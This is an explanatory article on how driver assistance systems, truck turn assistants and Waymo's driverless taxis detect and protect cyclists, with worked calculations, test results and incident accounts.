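The drift would be positive when the gap to the oncoming car looks large and negative when it looks small. The paper recommends studying oncoming vehicles that change speed during the manoeuvre, and argues that models of traffic should include everyone involved. Newer work on mixed traffic has not produced such a model for cyclists. For example, the predictor by Riehl and colleagues accounts for neighbouring cyclists, but its data included no cars.

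### A game-theoretic model of yielding

Game theory offers a way to derive the dependence between road users when recordings of it are scarce. Each driver has a cost for every combination of choices and picks the cheapest reply to what the other is expected to do. Suppose that waiting costs the overtaking driver 5 units, slowing down costs the oncoming driver 2, and a head-on conflict costs each of them 1,000. In each cell, the overtaking driver's cost comes first:

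| | Oncoming driver keeps speed | Oncoming driver slows down |
|---|---|---|
| Overtaking driver waits | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Overtaking driver pulls out | 1,000, 1,000 | 0, 2 |

Two of the four outcomes are stable (Nash equilibria), meaning that neither driver could do better by changing only their own choice. Either the overtaking driver waits and the oncoming driver keeps going, or the overtaking driver pulls out and the oncoming driver slows down. Traffic rules decide between them, since both are stable, by giving the oncoming driver priority. But once the overtaking car has pulled out and can no longer drop back, which happens 0.4 seconds after the cyclist swerves, the oncoming driver's best choice is to slow down, whoever has priority.

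The table also gives a rule for pulling out. It is worthwhile only if

P(oncoming driver keeps speed) × 1,000 < 5,

so the probability has to be below 0.5%. Even the optimistic 2% from the joint prediction is too high, and the driver should wait.

Many real drivers have another option, which is to squeeze past the cyclist without crossing far over the centre line. Say this costs the overtaking driver 1 unit in discomfort, costs the oncoming driver nothing and costs the cyclist 50 in fear and danger. A driver who ignores the cyclist's cost will then squeeze past instead of waiting, because 1 is less than 5. If the driver counts the cyclist's cost with a weight w, waiting is better when

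1 + 50 × w > 5,

that is, when w is above 0.08. The numbers are invented, but they reproduce the pattern that the Chalmers researchers found, in which the oncoming car keeps its space and the cyclist loses some. They also show what a passing-distance law or a warning has to do, which is to make squeezing past cost the driver more than waiting.

The model's main weakness is its assumption that both drivers have seen each other and understand the situation. An oncoming driver looking at a phone keeps their speed without choosing to. A braking system can use a game-theory model to anticipate how attentive people will respond, but it must account separately for those who don't respond at all.

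### Warning a driver who is about to overtake

Forward collision warnings are hard to time when a driver intends to overtake. In the UDRIVE recordings, drivers steered away an average of 2.1 seconds before they would have hit the cyclist. Earlier research had suggested a warning three seconds before impact for rear-end crashes, but a warning that early would often reach drivers who were about to steer anyway, and Kovaceva expects them to find it annoying. Euro NCAP's 2021 rules accepted warnings as late as 1.7 seconds before impact. In the example, a driver braking at 9 m/s² would have to start at least 0.8 seconds before impact to avoid hitting the cyclist, so a warning that late would leave only 0.9 seconds to react.

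A system could warn earlier if it had a model of what drivers normally do. Rasch and Dozza built one that estimates the probability of braking and of steering from the distance to the cyclist, the distance to the oncoming car and the sideways gap between those two. In 90% of cases, it correctly predicted whether drivers it had not been trained on would wait or overtake. If the model predicts that a driver will wait but the car is not slowing down, the system can warn early without bothering people who are behaving normally. Rasch cites simulations in which a warning of this kind reduced cyclist deaths by 53 to 96%. The range is wide, and the system still needs a trial with real drivers.

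Another model from the same thesis predicts when a driver will move back after passing the cyclist. It divides time into short steps and gives each step i a probability h_i that the driver starts to return. The probability that the driver has not yet started to return after n steps is

(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_n).

If h, the chance that a driver moves back into the original lane in a given step, is always 5%, 60% of drivers are still in the other lane, alongside or ahead of the cyclist, after ten steps. If an oncoming car raises h to 10%, only 35% are still there. In the real data, an oncoming car made drivers return sooner, which can bring the rear of the overtaking car close to the cyclist's front wheel.

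Driver models like these describe what drivers usually do, and drivers usually leave less room when a car is coming. Rasch and colleagues therefore warn that automated overtaking "cannot just rely on a reference driver model". Driver models are useful for deciding when a warning will seem reasonable, but the minimum clearance should be based on the cyclist's needs.

### Adaptive cruise control and lane centring near a cyclist

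Many cars can also control their speed and steering continuously while the driver supervises. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set speed until it detects something slower ahead, and then keeps a distance that grows with speed. A simple version uses

desired gap = standstill distance + time gap × own speed

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − desired gap) + k₂ × (speed of the road user ahead − own speed),

where k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car responds. With a standstill distance of 3 m and a time gap of 1.5 seconds, the car settles 11 m behind a cyclist doing 20 km/h. Cruise control normally brakes gently, and leaves hard braking to AEB.

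Lane centring uses the lane markings to steer the car towards the middle of the lane, and in its basic form it makes no room for a cyclist. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.6 m lane has 0.9 m on each side, which is the strip the cyclist in the example occupies. The cyclist's safety therefore depends on whether the cruise control detects that they are in the car's way. If it does, the car stays behind, but if it classifies a cyclist near the edge as outside the lane, the car may continue at full speed with almost no clearance.

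When a driver steers out to overtake a cyclist, cruise control usually accelerates again because the cyclist is no longer ahead. This shortens the manoeuvre, but it is the wrong response if the driver has moved out only to see whether a car is coming.

### The 2022 AAA tests

For *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* (2022), the American Automobile Association (AAA) tested a 2021 Hyundai Santa Fe, a 2021 Subaru Forester and a 2020 Tesla Model 3 with cruise control and lane centring switched on. Each car made five runs in each situation, and the test driver did not intervene.

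In one AAA test, a car travelling at 72 km/h approached a cyclist target from behind as the target moved at 24 km/h near the right edge of the lane. In another, the target crossed at 15 km/h in front of a car travelling at 40 km/h. AAA also sent a soft dummy car straddling the centre line at 24 km/h towards the test car, which was travelling at 40 km/h.

| | Hyundai | Subaru | Tesla |
|---|---|---|---|
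| Cyclist ahead: collisions | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Cyclist ahead: time to collision when braking began, s | 1.6 to 6.2 | 2.7 to 4.0 | 5.4 to 7.2 |
| Cyclist ahead: smallest gap, m | 0 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| Crossing cyclist: collisions | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Oncoming car: collisions | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

None of the cars tried to pass the cyclist ahead, but the Hyundai was inconsistent and twice needed emergency braking. In one of those runs, its front was already level with the cyclist when it had slowed to the same speed, leaving 8 cm between them. AAA did not count this as a collision. The lane was about 3 m wide, so a car in the middle had less than 0.6 m on each side, and the cyclist target extended about that far in from the line. Lane centring would therefore be expected to leave a gap of a few centimetres. The Tesla responded consistently to both the cyclist and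 a slow car, while the other two cars responded more consistently to the slow car.

The Subaru gave no warning and did not brake for the crossing cyclist in any run. AAA disqualified two of the five runs because the test driver touched the brake pedal in the last half second, but the system had not reacted by then. The Hyundai began braking an average of 0.84 seconds before impact, and the Tesla 1.04 seconds. The Tesla twice cleared the bicycle by only about 10 cm.

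The Hyundai and the Subaru did not brake for the oncoming car. The Tesla slowed to about 4 km/h before hitting it, but only started braking almost three seconds after detecting it, compared with 0.4 seconds for a slow car ahead. AAA suggests the system was uncertain how to respond. The test speeds were much lower than those on a real rural road, where the cars would have had less time to brake.

These results are too old to show how cars sold in 2026 perform. *Vehicles With Assisted Driving Systems Struggle With Collision Tests* (White, 2022) reports that Subaru had already improved its system for the 2022 Forester, although the company's statement gave no test results. Newer track tests and ratings cover braking for cyclists in much more detail, but there is far less public evidence on overtaking. AAA tested the cyclist and the oncoming car separately, so its results do not show what any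 of the three systems would do if a driver pulled out round a cyclist and met an oncoming car.

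## Trucks turning across a cyclist's path

A truck that has overtaken a cyclist can cut across the cyclist's path at the next junction if it turns towards the kerb while the cyclist rides straight on beside it. In countries that drive on the right, this is a right turn. In 2021, 199 cyclists in the EU died in crashes involving trucks, according to *Required Field of View of a Sensor* (2024), a study from Graz University of Technology. Euro NCAP's *Collision Avoidance Frontal Collisions Truck-to-Vulnerable Road User Test Protocol* (2025) cites British data in which turns towards the kerb account for about 22% of cyclist deaths in truck crashes, and about 40% of those in London.

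The first contact often happens at low speed, and the driver may not notice it. The truck's flat front or side knocks the cyclist down, and the wheels then run over them.

### The blind area and the trailer's path

A truck driver sits high up, on the side of the cab away from the kerb. To see a cyclist through the passenger window, the driver has to look over its lower edge. Beside the door there is a strip where even the cyclist's head is below that line of sight:

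width of the strip = distance from eye to window × (height of window edge − height of cyclist) ÷ (height of eye − height of window edge).

If a truck driver's eyes are 2.6 m above the road and 1.9 m from the passenger window, and the window's lower edge is 2.0 m above the road, a cyclist whose head is at 1.6 m is completely hidden within 1.3 m of the door. Further back, the driver depends on mirrors. Checking all of them can take up to four seconds, and the European rules for adjusting them are based on the truck and the other road user standing still.

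In one crash that the Graz researchers reconstructed, the cyclist came into the driver's view six seconds before impact, when the traffic light turned green. About two seconds before impact, the right side of the cab hid the cyclist again, and the mirrors did not show them either. At that moment the driver also had to watch oncoming traffic and steer slightly left to get round the corner.

Trucks swing out like this because their rear wheels take a tighter path than the front ones. In a long, steady turn, the radius of the trailer's path is

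trailer radius = √(front radius² − tractor wheelbase² − trailer length²),

where trailer length means the distance from the coupling to the trailer's axles. With a front radius of 12 m, a tractor wheelbase of 3.7 m and a trailer length of 7.7 m, the trailer follows a radius of 8.4 m. Its wheels run 3.6 m further in than the front wheels, which is a full lane width. A right-angled corner ends before the difference becomes quite that large, but a cyclist who stops clear of the cab can still be in the path of the trailer.

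### The timing of the turn

Suppose a truck is approaching a junction at 15 km/h (4.2 m/s), and a cyclist at 20 km/h (5.6 m/s) is 10 m behind the front of the cab. The cyclist gains 1.4 m every second and draws level after

10 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 7 seconds.

The truck covers 30 m in that time. A driver who checked the mirror 30 m before the corner would have seen the cyclist well back, beside the trailer, but by the corner the cyclist is next to the door. If the truck slows to 10 km/h for the turn, the cyclist catches up even faster, gaining 2.8 m every second and drawing level in 3.6 seconds, which is less time than a slow check of all the mirrors takes.

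The truck may also have overtaken the cyclist just before turning. In TU Dresden's *Discussion surrounding turning assistants for trucks*, the crash researcher Thomas Unger cites a thesis which found that the truck and the bicycle were moving in the same direction in 90% of the turning crashes it studied, but which could not establish which had passed the other. A sensor therefore has to recognise cyclists falling back along the truck as well as those catching up. In *"Blind spot" accidents*, from Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt), almost all the crashes examined happened without the traffic stopping first.

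### What UN Regulations 151 and 159 require

Two United Nations regulations set minimum standards for warning truck and bus drivers. Regulation 151, which the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 105/00* (2023) reprints in full, deals with bicycles beside the vehicle. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 159* (2021) deals with pedestrians and cyclists just in front of a vehicle that is about to move off. The main conditions for heavy trucks are:

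| | Regulation 151 (blind-spot information) | Regulation 159 (moving-off information) |
|---|---|---|
| Truck's speed | 0 to 30 km/h | Stationary, or straight ahead below 10 km/h |
| Cyclist's speed | 5 to 20 km/h | 3 to 5 km/h when crossing, 0 to 10 km/h when riding ahead |
| Cyclist's position | Mainly 0.9 to 4.25 m to the side | From 0.8 m to at most 3.7 m ahead |
| First signal | A light on the kerb side | A light |
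| Stronger warning | Light, sound or vibration | At least two of these |
| What the driver may switch off | Only the stronger warning | The whole system, until the next start |

Both apply only in light above 15 lux, roughly a well-lit street at night.

The first signal under Regulation 151 has to come before the driver begins to turn. Some trucks start to swing out about 15 m before entering a narrow street, so the light must be on by then. If the truck needs more than 15 m to stop, the light has to come on earlier:

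stopping distance = 1.4 × speed + speed² ÷ (2 × 5),

with speed in m/s. This allows the driver 1.4 seconds to react and assumes braking at 5 m/s². The truck in the example needs only 7.6 m, so the 15 m limit applies. At that point it is 3.6 seconds from the collision, and the cyclist is still 5 m behind the front of the cab. The light may not come on more than about 38 m before the collision point, since a light that is always on tells the driver nothing.

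In the standard test, the truck drives straight past a moving bicycle dummy without turning or indicating. The light must come on for the bicycle but not for a roadside traffic sign. On heavy trucks, it must also stay on while the driver steers away from the cyclist, as long as steering back could still cause a collision.

The system cannot determine in advance how sharply the driver will turn. Regulation 151 acknowledges that one test case could require a signal and another forbid it when the truck and bicycle are in exactly the same positions, because the two cases assume different turns. It therefore drops the limit on early signals for test cases outside the standard set.

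These conditions exclude a cyclist or e-scooter rider travelling at 25 km/h, which is too fast for the requirement. Regulation 151 also covers only collisions in which the bicycle would hit the first 6 m of the truck's side, so it does not require a signal for a rider whom only the trailer would hit. Regulation 159 does not require the system to follow the steering when the truck turns. *Required Field of View of a Sensor* points out that neither regulation includes a test in which a truck moves off and turns at the same time.

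The EU has required blind-spot detection on new truck models since 2022 and on all newly registered trucks since 2024. Australia has required it on new models over 8 tonnes since November 2025 and will require it on all new trucks of that size from February 2027.

### Braking during the turn

A warning that waits until the truck starts to turn usually comes too late. Suppose the side of the truck is 1.5 m from the line along which the cyclist is riding, and its front corner begins a turn with a radius of 10 m. The corner reaches the cyclist's line after

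10 × arccos(1 − 1.5 ÷ 10) ≈ 5.5 m,

with the angle in radians. At 15 km/h, this takes 1.3 seconds.

The Graz researchers assumed that an alert driver reacts to a warning in 0.8 seconds and an automatic system in 0.2 seconds, and that the brakes then take half a second to reach a deceleration of 5 m/s². The driver would need 6.1 m to stop and the automatic system 3.6 m. A driver warned as the turn begins would still be moving at about 8 km/h on reaching the cyclist's path, fast enough to knock the cyclist down. If the driver took the 1.4 seconds that Regulation 151 allows for a reaction, the truck would reach the cyclist's path before braking began. The automatic system could wait almost half a second to confirm that the truck is turning and still stop in time.

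That half second also reduces false activation. Before the turn, the system can only predict what the driver will do, but once the truck is turning, it can detect the turn from the truck's steering and movement. A UN working document, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Blind Spot Information System for the Detection of Bicycles*, proposes automatic braking as the next step, for a truck at about 15 km/h that has begun to turn and has detected a bicycle with high confidence. Regulators had already adopted an amendment to Regulation 151 partly to make automatic braking easier to introduce, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R151* (2022).

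Manufacturers have introduced turn-assistance systems without waiting for a requirement. Malczyk and Bende, in *Crashes between Heavy Vehicles and Bicyclists*, date one manufacturer's series-production turn assistant to 2016. Turpen (2026), in *Daimler's newest active safety tech helps big rigs avoid big crashes*, describes turning protection for Daimler Truck's Freightliner and Western Star models in North America.

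### Euro NCAP's truck tests

Euro NCAP also rates trucks, with tests of its own that go beyond the legal minimum. Its July 2025 protocol has two kinds of test with a cyclist target, both in daylight:

| | Truck's speed | Cyclist's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist crossing from the kerb side, automatic braking | 10 to 50 km/h | 15 km/h |
| Cyclist riding ahead, automatic braking | 25 to 60 km/h | 20 km/h |
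| Cyclist riding ahead, warning only | 50 to 90 km/h | 20 km/h |

The test truck is half loaded, and a tractor unit pulls a trailer. According to the protocol's introduction, trucks will be rewarded for braking automatically for a cyclist while turning towards the kerb, but the details of that test are given only as "To be defined". The two existing tests cover crossing and riding-ahead crashes, which in the British data account for about 17% of cyclist deaths in truck crashes and only 2% of such deaths in urban areas. The missing test therefore concerns more deaths than the two existing ones combined, especially in cities.

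Buyers therefore cannot infer from a truck's overall score how well it would brake for a cyclist beside it in a turn. This applies even to the highest-scoring trucks in Euro NCAP's *Driving change*, the Scania L-series with 90% and the Mercedes-Benz Actros and Volvo FM with 88%. Automatic braking for pedestrians and cyclists ahead will become mandatory on new trucks in 2028, but for turns towards the kerb the law requires only information and a warning.

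### How many crashes the systems could prevent

In 2026, Daimler Truck published a study with the testing company DEKRA and VUFO, a crash research institute in Dresden. *ADAS Technology Can Protect Pedestrians and Cyclists from Big Trucks* (Walford, 2026) reports the main results. The partners took 75 crashes from 2015 to 2024 from their own databases, all in which a truck over 3.5 tonnes killed or seriously injured a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. They assessed every crash by the same scheme to judge whether particular systems could have prevented it or made it less severe.

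Automatic braking could have helped in 81% of cases involving cyclists, and a direct view from the cab in 80%. For pedestrians, automatic braking could have helped in 100% of cases, collision warnings in 94% and a direct view in 93%. Blind-spot warnings could have helped in 83% of cases involving motorcyclists. The study also recommends side guards and wheel guards, which can keep a cyclist from going under the wheels after a collision.

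These percentages include crashes in which the system would only have reduced the injuries. The sample is also small, at 75 crashes. If two shares of the same group round to neighbouring percentages, such as 80% and 81%, the group must contain more than 50 crashes. Pedestrians also have such a pair (93% and 94%), and 75 crashes cannot contain two groups of that size. At least some of the figures must therefore leave out part of their group or weight the cases.

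Daimler Truck has a commercial interest in the result. A company release in Automotive World (2025) promotes its Frontguard Assist, Active Sideguard Assist 2 and Active Brake Assist 6 as protection for pedestrians and cyclists. The study is more credible because two partners came from outside the company, but the finding that a direct view helps cyclists about as often as automatic braking is perhaps more persuasive, since it does not help the company sell electronics.

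The Graz study had public funding and asked a stricter question. Its authors reconstructed 38 Austrian crashes between trucks and cyclists and simulated each again with a warning or braking system, counting only those that the system would have avoided completely. Each row of the table adds a condition to those above it:

| Condition | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|
| No further assumptions | 10 of 38 (26.3%) |
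| System also works below 10 km/h and when moving off | 19 (50.0%) |
| No hedges, fences or other objects block the view | 22 (57.9%) |
| Cyclists obey the traffic rules | 25 (65.8%) |

The truck's designers control only the second row, so the lower half of the range is more realistic. Even that assumes sensors with unlimited range and an attentive driver. Another eight crashes depended on predicting the cyclist's path, which the researchers consider unlikely to succeed early enough. The result is not specific to turning trucks, because the sample also includes crossing and oncoming crashes.

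Other estimates that the Graz researchers collected for cyclists range from 10% to 78%. A German estimate for cyclists and pedestrians together is that the system could prevent 42.8% of crashes but only 31.4% of deaths. In *Germany gives seal of approval to truck turning assistant* (2019), insurance experts expected 60% fewer serious collisions between cyclists and turning trucks. Most of these figures assume that every truck has the system, but many trucks on the road are older than the rules. DEKRA (2025) lists truck turning crashes among the types that remain a problem.

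### Warnings that drivers ignore

A truck in a city meets cyclists all day. Suppose a cyclist enters its blind-spot zone 50 times a day on 220 days a year, the system signals each time, and one of those 11,000 signals precedes a conflict that the driver would otherwise have missed. If every signal were a loud alarm, the driver would soon ignore it or switch it off.

Regulation 151 is meant to avoid this by using a light for the first signal and keeping the stronger warning for when a collision becomes likely. The light must be at least 30° to the side, where it does not disturb a driver looking ahead but is visible to one looking towards the turn. But a driver watching oncoming traffic on the other side, as in the crash the Graz researchers reconstructed, may not see it.

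Autohaus' *Allianz Umfrage* reports that half the truck drivers in a survey by the insurer Allianz switched off driver assistance systems, and VerkehrsRundschau's *DGUV* reports an appeal from Germany's statutory accident insurance to leave them on. Both articles cover driver assistance in general, so they do not show how many drivers switch off turn warnings.

Some turn assistants give far more false alarms than others. *Required Field of View of a Sensor* summarises a test of nine retrofit products by the German motoring club ADAC, in which two were rated good and four failed. The good ones gave no false alarms, while those that failed gave many and often warned too late. Some products detected a cyclist only if the cyclist was overtaking the truck, and one worked only with the indicator on.

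Some evidence also suggests that drivers respond to warnings. In a before-and-after study of a retrofit system, also cited there, the number of warnings fell after the system was activated. The study estimated that the system could prevent up to a third of crashes, assuming that crashes fall in proportion to warnings. In a simulation, the same kind of system prevented an average of 15% of crashes.

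### Direct vision from the cab

A cab that lets the driver see the cyclist directly produces no false alarms. In the earlier example, lowering the driver's seat and the window by half a metre puts the window edge at 1.5 m, just below the top of the cyclist's helmet. The driver can then see at least part of the cyclist's head even right beside the door, so the blind strip is gone. A glass panel in the lower part of the door would let the driver see more of the cyclist.

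New requirements for the direct view from trucks, buses and coaches are meant to reduce the blind spots in front and to the side, according to Germany's Federal Ministry of Transport. Euro NCAP's testers praised the Scania L-series, which has a low-entry cab, for its exceptional direct vision.

A better view helps only if the driver looks at the right moment. The reasons the Graz researchers cite for these crashes include drivers looking in the right direction without noticing the cyclist, or looking too early or too late. A lower cab also doesn't let the driver see a cyclist who is beside the trailer, 10 m back, and will be next to the door seven seconds later.

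## Hidden cyclists, opening doors and falls: Waymo's driverless cars

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. Its cars have lidar, radar and cameras facing in every direction, far more than driver assistance normally uses, and no human driver who could be distracted or check a mirror too late. They therefore show which problems remain with much richer sensing, such as cyclists riding out from behind trucks, passengers opening doors in front of cyclists, and people falling over.

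### The cyclist behind the truck

On 6 February 2024, a Waymo car hit a cyclist at 17th and Mississippi streets in San Francisco, the local news site Mission Local reported that day. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces Waymo's account to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. All four approaches to the junction had stop signs. The Waymo stopped, waited its turn and drove straight on, while a delivery truck coming the other way was already in the middle of the junction. As the Waymo passed the rear of the truck, the cyclist, who had been riding behind the truck, turned sharply left across the car's path. The car braked heavily but still hit the cyclist, who reported minor injuries.

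Waymo also told NHTSA that the cyclist had entered the junction without stopping or yielding, though this is the company's statement rather than a regulator's finding. California's Department of Motor Vehicles was reviewing the collision the next day, according to Reuters' *Waymo robotaxi accident with San Francisco cyclist draws regulatory review* (2024). Reuters later corrected the article to say that the cyclist, not the truck, had turned. A cyclist who followed the truck straight across would have passed the Waymo on the other side of the road, so software that allowed for a hidden cyclist but assumed they would ride straight on would have had no reason to slow down.

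The car was travelling at 11 mph (18 km/h), according to the crash report. With the braking and delay assumed in earlier examples, a car at that speed needs 2.8 m to stop. Without braking, it would cover that distance in 0.57 seconds, while a cyclist at 15 km/h would travel 2.4 m. If the Waymo braked as assumed, the cyclist must have been less than about 2.4 m from its path when they came into view. It would also explain the collision if the software responded late, which the published account does not rule out.

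### Planning for a rider who may not be there

The planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, works out which parts of the road are hidden from the sensors. It then places an imaginary rider at the edge of the hidden area, heading for the car's path, and looks for a speed at which the car could still avoid that rider. It repeats this many times a second, so the car can speed up again once the sensors show that the space is empty.

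Suppose a van is parked beside the road and a rider comes out from behind it at speed u. If the gap between the van and the car's path is g, the rider reaches the path after g ÷ u seconds. A car at speed v would cover v × g ÷ u in that time, and it can always stop short of the rider if its stopping distance is no longer than that:

delay × v + v² ÷ (2 × deceleration) ≤ v × g ÷ u.

Dividing by v and rearranging gives

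highest safe speed = 2 × deceleration × (g ÷ u − delay).

A cyclist at 15 km/h covers a gap of 2.5 m in 0.6 seconds (g ÷ u). With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 9 m/s², the highest safe speed for the car is 5.4 m/s, or 19 km/h. At or below that speed, the front of the car cannot hit the cyclist, although the cyclist could still ride into its side.

| Imaginary road user | Highest safe speed, gap of 1.5 m | Highest safe speed, gap of 2.5 m |
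|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walking at 5 km/h | 51 km/h | 97 km/h |
| Pedestrian running at 10 km/h | 16 km/h | 39 km/h |
| Cyclist at 15 km/h | 4 km/h | 19 km/h |
| E-scooter rider at 20 km/h | None | 10 km/h |

If the hidden rider is a cyclist, each extra metre between the van and the car raises the car's safe speed by about 16 km/h, so a planner can often move the car over instead of slowing it down. But the planner also has to account for how likely a hidden rider is, because a car that prepared for an e-scooter behind every parked vehicle would make very little progress.

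One way to estimate this is to record who normally appears at each place. IPQwery's *Waymo LLC*, a list of the company's patents and applications, includes an application on the subject published in July 2026. Waymo's cars would record a characteristic, such as speed, of the road users they observe at a location. A car passing the same place could then use that record to set the imaginary rider's speed. At an alley where almost everyone walks, the planner could use the top row of the table, but at the end of a cycle path it would need the lower ones. The method would do worst in rare cases, such as a single fast e-scooter in an alley full of pedestrians.

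Another application covers a car that has stopped because something blocks its view. A remote human operator can let the car creep forward a set distance while it monitors for changes. In the San Francisco collision, the car could also have waited at the stop line until the truck had passed, which would have delayed it by a second or two.

### Simulated braking for hidden cyclists

Cars with a driver also encounter cyclists hidden from view. The US Department of Transportation's *Simulation Study Revealed That Crash Frequency was Reduced* (2025) summarises German research by Siebke, Bäumler and colleagues on automatic emergency braking at junctions. In one simulated situation, a car went straight on as a cyclist appeared from the left behind an obstruction. In the other, a car turned right as a cyclist came out of the driver's blind spot and crossed ahead. The simulated drivers varied in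 where they looked and how fast they reacted. To keep the simulation realistic, the researchers used a drone to film cars and cyclists at a Dresden junction without traffic lights.

They tried sensors with three fields of view. The table shows how many fewer crashes happened than without automatic braking:

| Total field of view | Cyclist from the left, behind an obstruction | Car turning right, cyclist from the blind spot |
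|---|---|---|
| 100° | 87.0% fewer | 58.4% fewer |
| 180° | 88.4% fewer | 93.2% fewer |
| 210° | 88.4% fewer | 93.9% fewer |

For the cyclist from the left, the reported figures imply that 5.5% of runs ended in a crash without automatic braking, 0.72% with the narrowest sensor and 0.64% with the wider ones. The wider view made little difference because the obstruction blocks every sensor. By the bearing formula given earlier, a 100° sensor misses a 15 km/h cyclist on a collision course only when the car is travelling below about 13 km/h. In the right turn, the cyclist comes from beside the car, and widening the view from 100° to 180° cut the remaining crashes to about a sixth. Adding sensors therefore helps much more with blind spots than with obstructions.

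The large reduction for hidden cyclists is consistent with the strict speed limits in the previous table. Those limits apply when the rider appears at the worst possible moment, while the simulation averaged over many moments, in most of which the car and the cyclist would have missed each other anyway.

### Radio beacons on bicycles

A car can receive a radio signal from a bicycle even when a truck hides the cyclist. A beacon on the bicycle finds its position by satellite and broadcasts its position, speed and direction several times a second. A car that receives the signal can calculate the time to collision as if its own sensors had detected the cyclist. Engineers call this communication V2X, short for "vehicle to everything".

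*New Federal Legislation Would Make It Safer to Ride Your Bike* (Bell, 2026) lists members of the Coalition for Cyclist Safety, which wants to bring bicycles into V2X. They include the carmakers Audi and Volkswagen, the supplier Bosch Engineering, the bicycle companies Trek, Specialized, SRAM, Shimano and Canyon, and the American cycling organisations League of American Bicyclists and PeopleForBikes, which is Bell's own. Some of these companies could profit from selling the equipment, but the cycling organisations represent the people it is meant to protect.

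The main objection is that beacons protect only riders who have one, and only from cars that can receive the signal. If 30% of cyclists carry a beacon and half of cars have a receiver, the share of encounters covered is

0.30 × 0.50 = 15%.

Children and people on old or borrowed bicycles would probably be among the last to get one.

Beacons could put cyclists who don't have them in more danger. Suppose a planner puts the chance of a cyclist behind a truck at 5%, and 80% of cyclists have beacons. If it receives no signal and treats that as evidence that no cyclist is there, its estimate drops to about 1%, and it may let the car go faster. A cyclist without a beacon then faces the same kind of danger as one who turns without signalling in front of software that expects an arm signal. Designers can avoid this by making the car more cautious when it receives a signal but never less cautious when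 it doesn't. This gives up part of the benefit, since the car must still slow down for hidden areas that turn out to be empty.

Satellite positions can also be wrong by several metres among tall buildings, which is enough to make it unclear whether a rider is in a cycle lane or in the car's path.

### A door opened into the cycle lane

On 16 February 2025, Jenifer Hanki was cycling along 7th Street in San Francisco when she hit a door that a Waymo passenger had opened, according to the lawsuit she filed that June. The details that follow are allegations from *Complaint for Monetary and Punitive Damages*, written by her lawyers, Stephenson and Noosha (2025).

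They allege that a driverless Waymo with four passengers had stopped between the cycle lane and the kerb, where signs prohibited stopping. A passenger in the back opened the left door into the cycle lane, directly in front of Hanki. Another driverless Waymo was pulling towards the kerb to drop off passengers and had partly entered the cycle lane, which left her no room to swerve. She hit the door, was thrown sideways into the moving Waymo and suffered serious injuries.

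Waymo's Safe Exit system is supposed to alert passengers to approaching cyclists. The lawyers allege that the passenger received no alert and that the system was therefore defective. They also accuse Waymo of intentional battery, arguing that it knew its drop-offs were substantially certain to injure cyclists. This is a much bolder claim than the one about a defective warning, and it would need evidence of what the company knew.

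San Francisco recorded 203 collisions with opening doors between 2012 and 2015, about one a week, according to city research cited in Waymo's *Beyond the bike lane* (2021). Passengers in a driverless taxi have no driver to check the mirror and tell them to wait.

A car with sensors on every side should detect an approaching cyclist easily, but warning the passenger in time is harder. A cyclist at 20 km/h needs about 4.3 m to brake to a stop, based on the Chalmers measurements, plus another 5.6 m if they take a second to respond. They then can't stop in time if a door opens less than 10 m ahead. If a passenger needs 1.5 seconds to notice an alert and let go of the handle, the car has to issue it while the cyclist is still more than 18 m away. An alert also fails if the passenger ignores it, but keeping the door locked for a few seconds doesn't depend on their attention. Euro NCAP's ratings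 include tests of door opening.

The moving Waymo had to predict Hanki's and the passenger's movements jointly, because Hanki's path depended on whether the passenger opened the door. A forecast of Hanki's movement alone would have shown her riding straight past. It might have helped if the stopped car had sent the moving one a message that its passengers were about to get out.

### Stopping in cycle lanes

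Hanki's lawyers also allege that Waymo's cars routinely pick up and drop off passengers in cycle lanes and at prohibited kerbs. They contrast this with the safety plan that Waymo gave the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service. According to the plan, the car "factors in compliance with applicable stopping, standing, and parking laws", which is less than a promise of full compliance. Waymo asked the commission in *Advice Letter 0004* to approve an updated plan, dated January 2026, after the state had allowed the company to expand its service.

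The British cycling news site road.cc reported that the first car had stopped in the cycle lane, but according to the complaint, it was stopped beside the lane and only the other car had entered it. A rule against stopping in cycle lanes would therefore not have kept the first car away from that kerb, though the signs there should have.

The wider dispute is about whether such a rule is realistic. Months before November 2026, Waymo warned that avoiding cycle lanes was "too high a bar", according to road.cc's *New patent enables driverless taxis to brake or swerve if a cyclist* (2026). The practical case for some flexibility is that a taxi that stops outside a kerbside cycle lane makes passengers step out into the path of cyclists, and one that drives on to the next legal space may leave a disabled passenger far from their destination.

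A cyclist whose lane is blocked by a stopped taxi has to move into traffic. If the cyclist is riding at 20 km/h and a car is 25 m behind at 50 km/h, the driver has three seconds before reaching them. This is the same problem as the pothole in the overtaking example, except that someone chose to put the obstacle there. Waymo can program its cars never to stop in cycle lanes, so the fact that human taxi drivers also do it is a weak defence.

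Waymo has endorsed the League of American Bicyclists' work on driverless cars, according to Waymo's *Advocacy meets innovation*. Under the League's guidelines, driverless cars should detect all types of bicycles, predict what cyclists will do and yield appropriately.

### Recognising a fall

In November 2026, road.cc reported that Waymo had applied to patent a way for its cars to recognise from body posture that a pedestrian or cyclist is falling, so that they can brake or swerve. Waymo filed the application in July, and it became public on 5 November. Its drawings show cameras and laser sensors measuring several points on a person's body.

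Waymo was already using such points to interpret posture. Waymo's *Utilizing key point and pose estimation* (2022) explains that a rectangle around a pedestrian does not show whether they are standing or sitting. Head direction often indicates where someone plans to go, while body direction shows where they are already heading. Software could recognise a fall by checking whether the head and shoulders drop quickly and stop being above the feet or wheels.

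A cyclist who topples sideways from a slight lean takes about a second to reach the ground, and their head can land 1.7 m to the side, which is more than the 1.5 m of clearance in the overtaking example. If the car detects the fall halfway through rather than at the end, it gains half a second of braking, which takes 16 km/h off its speed. The risk is that the car brakes when no one is falling, since people also bend down to tie their shoes and cyclists lean over as they get off.

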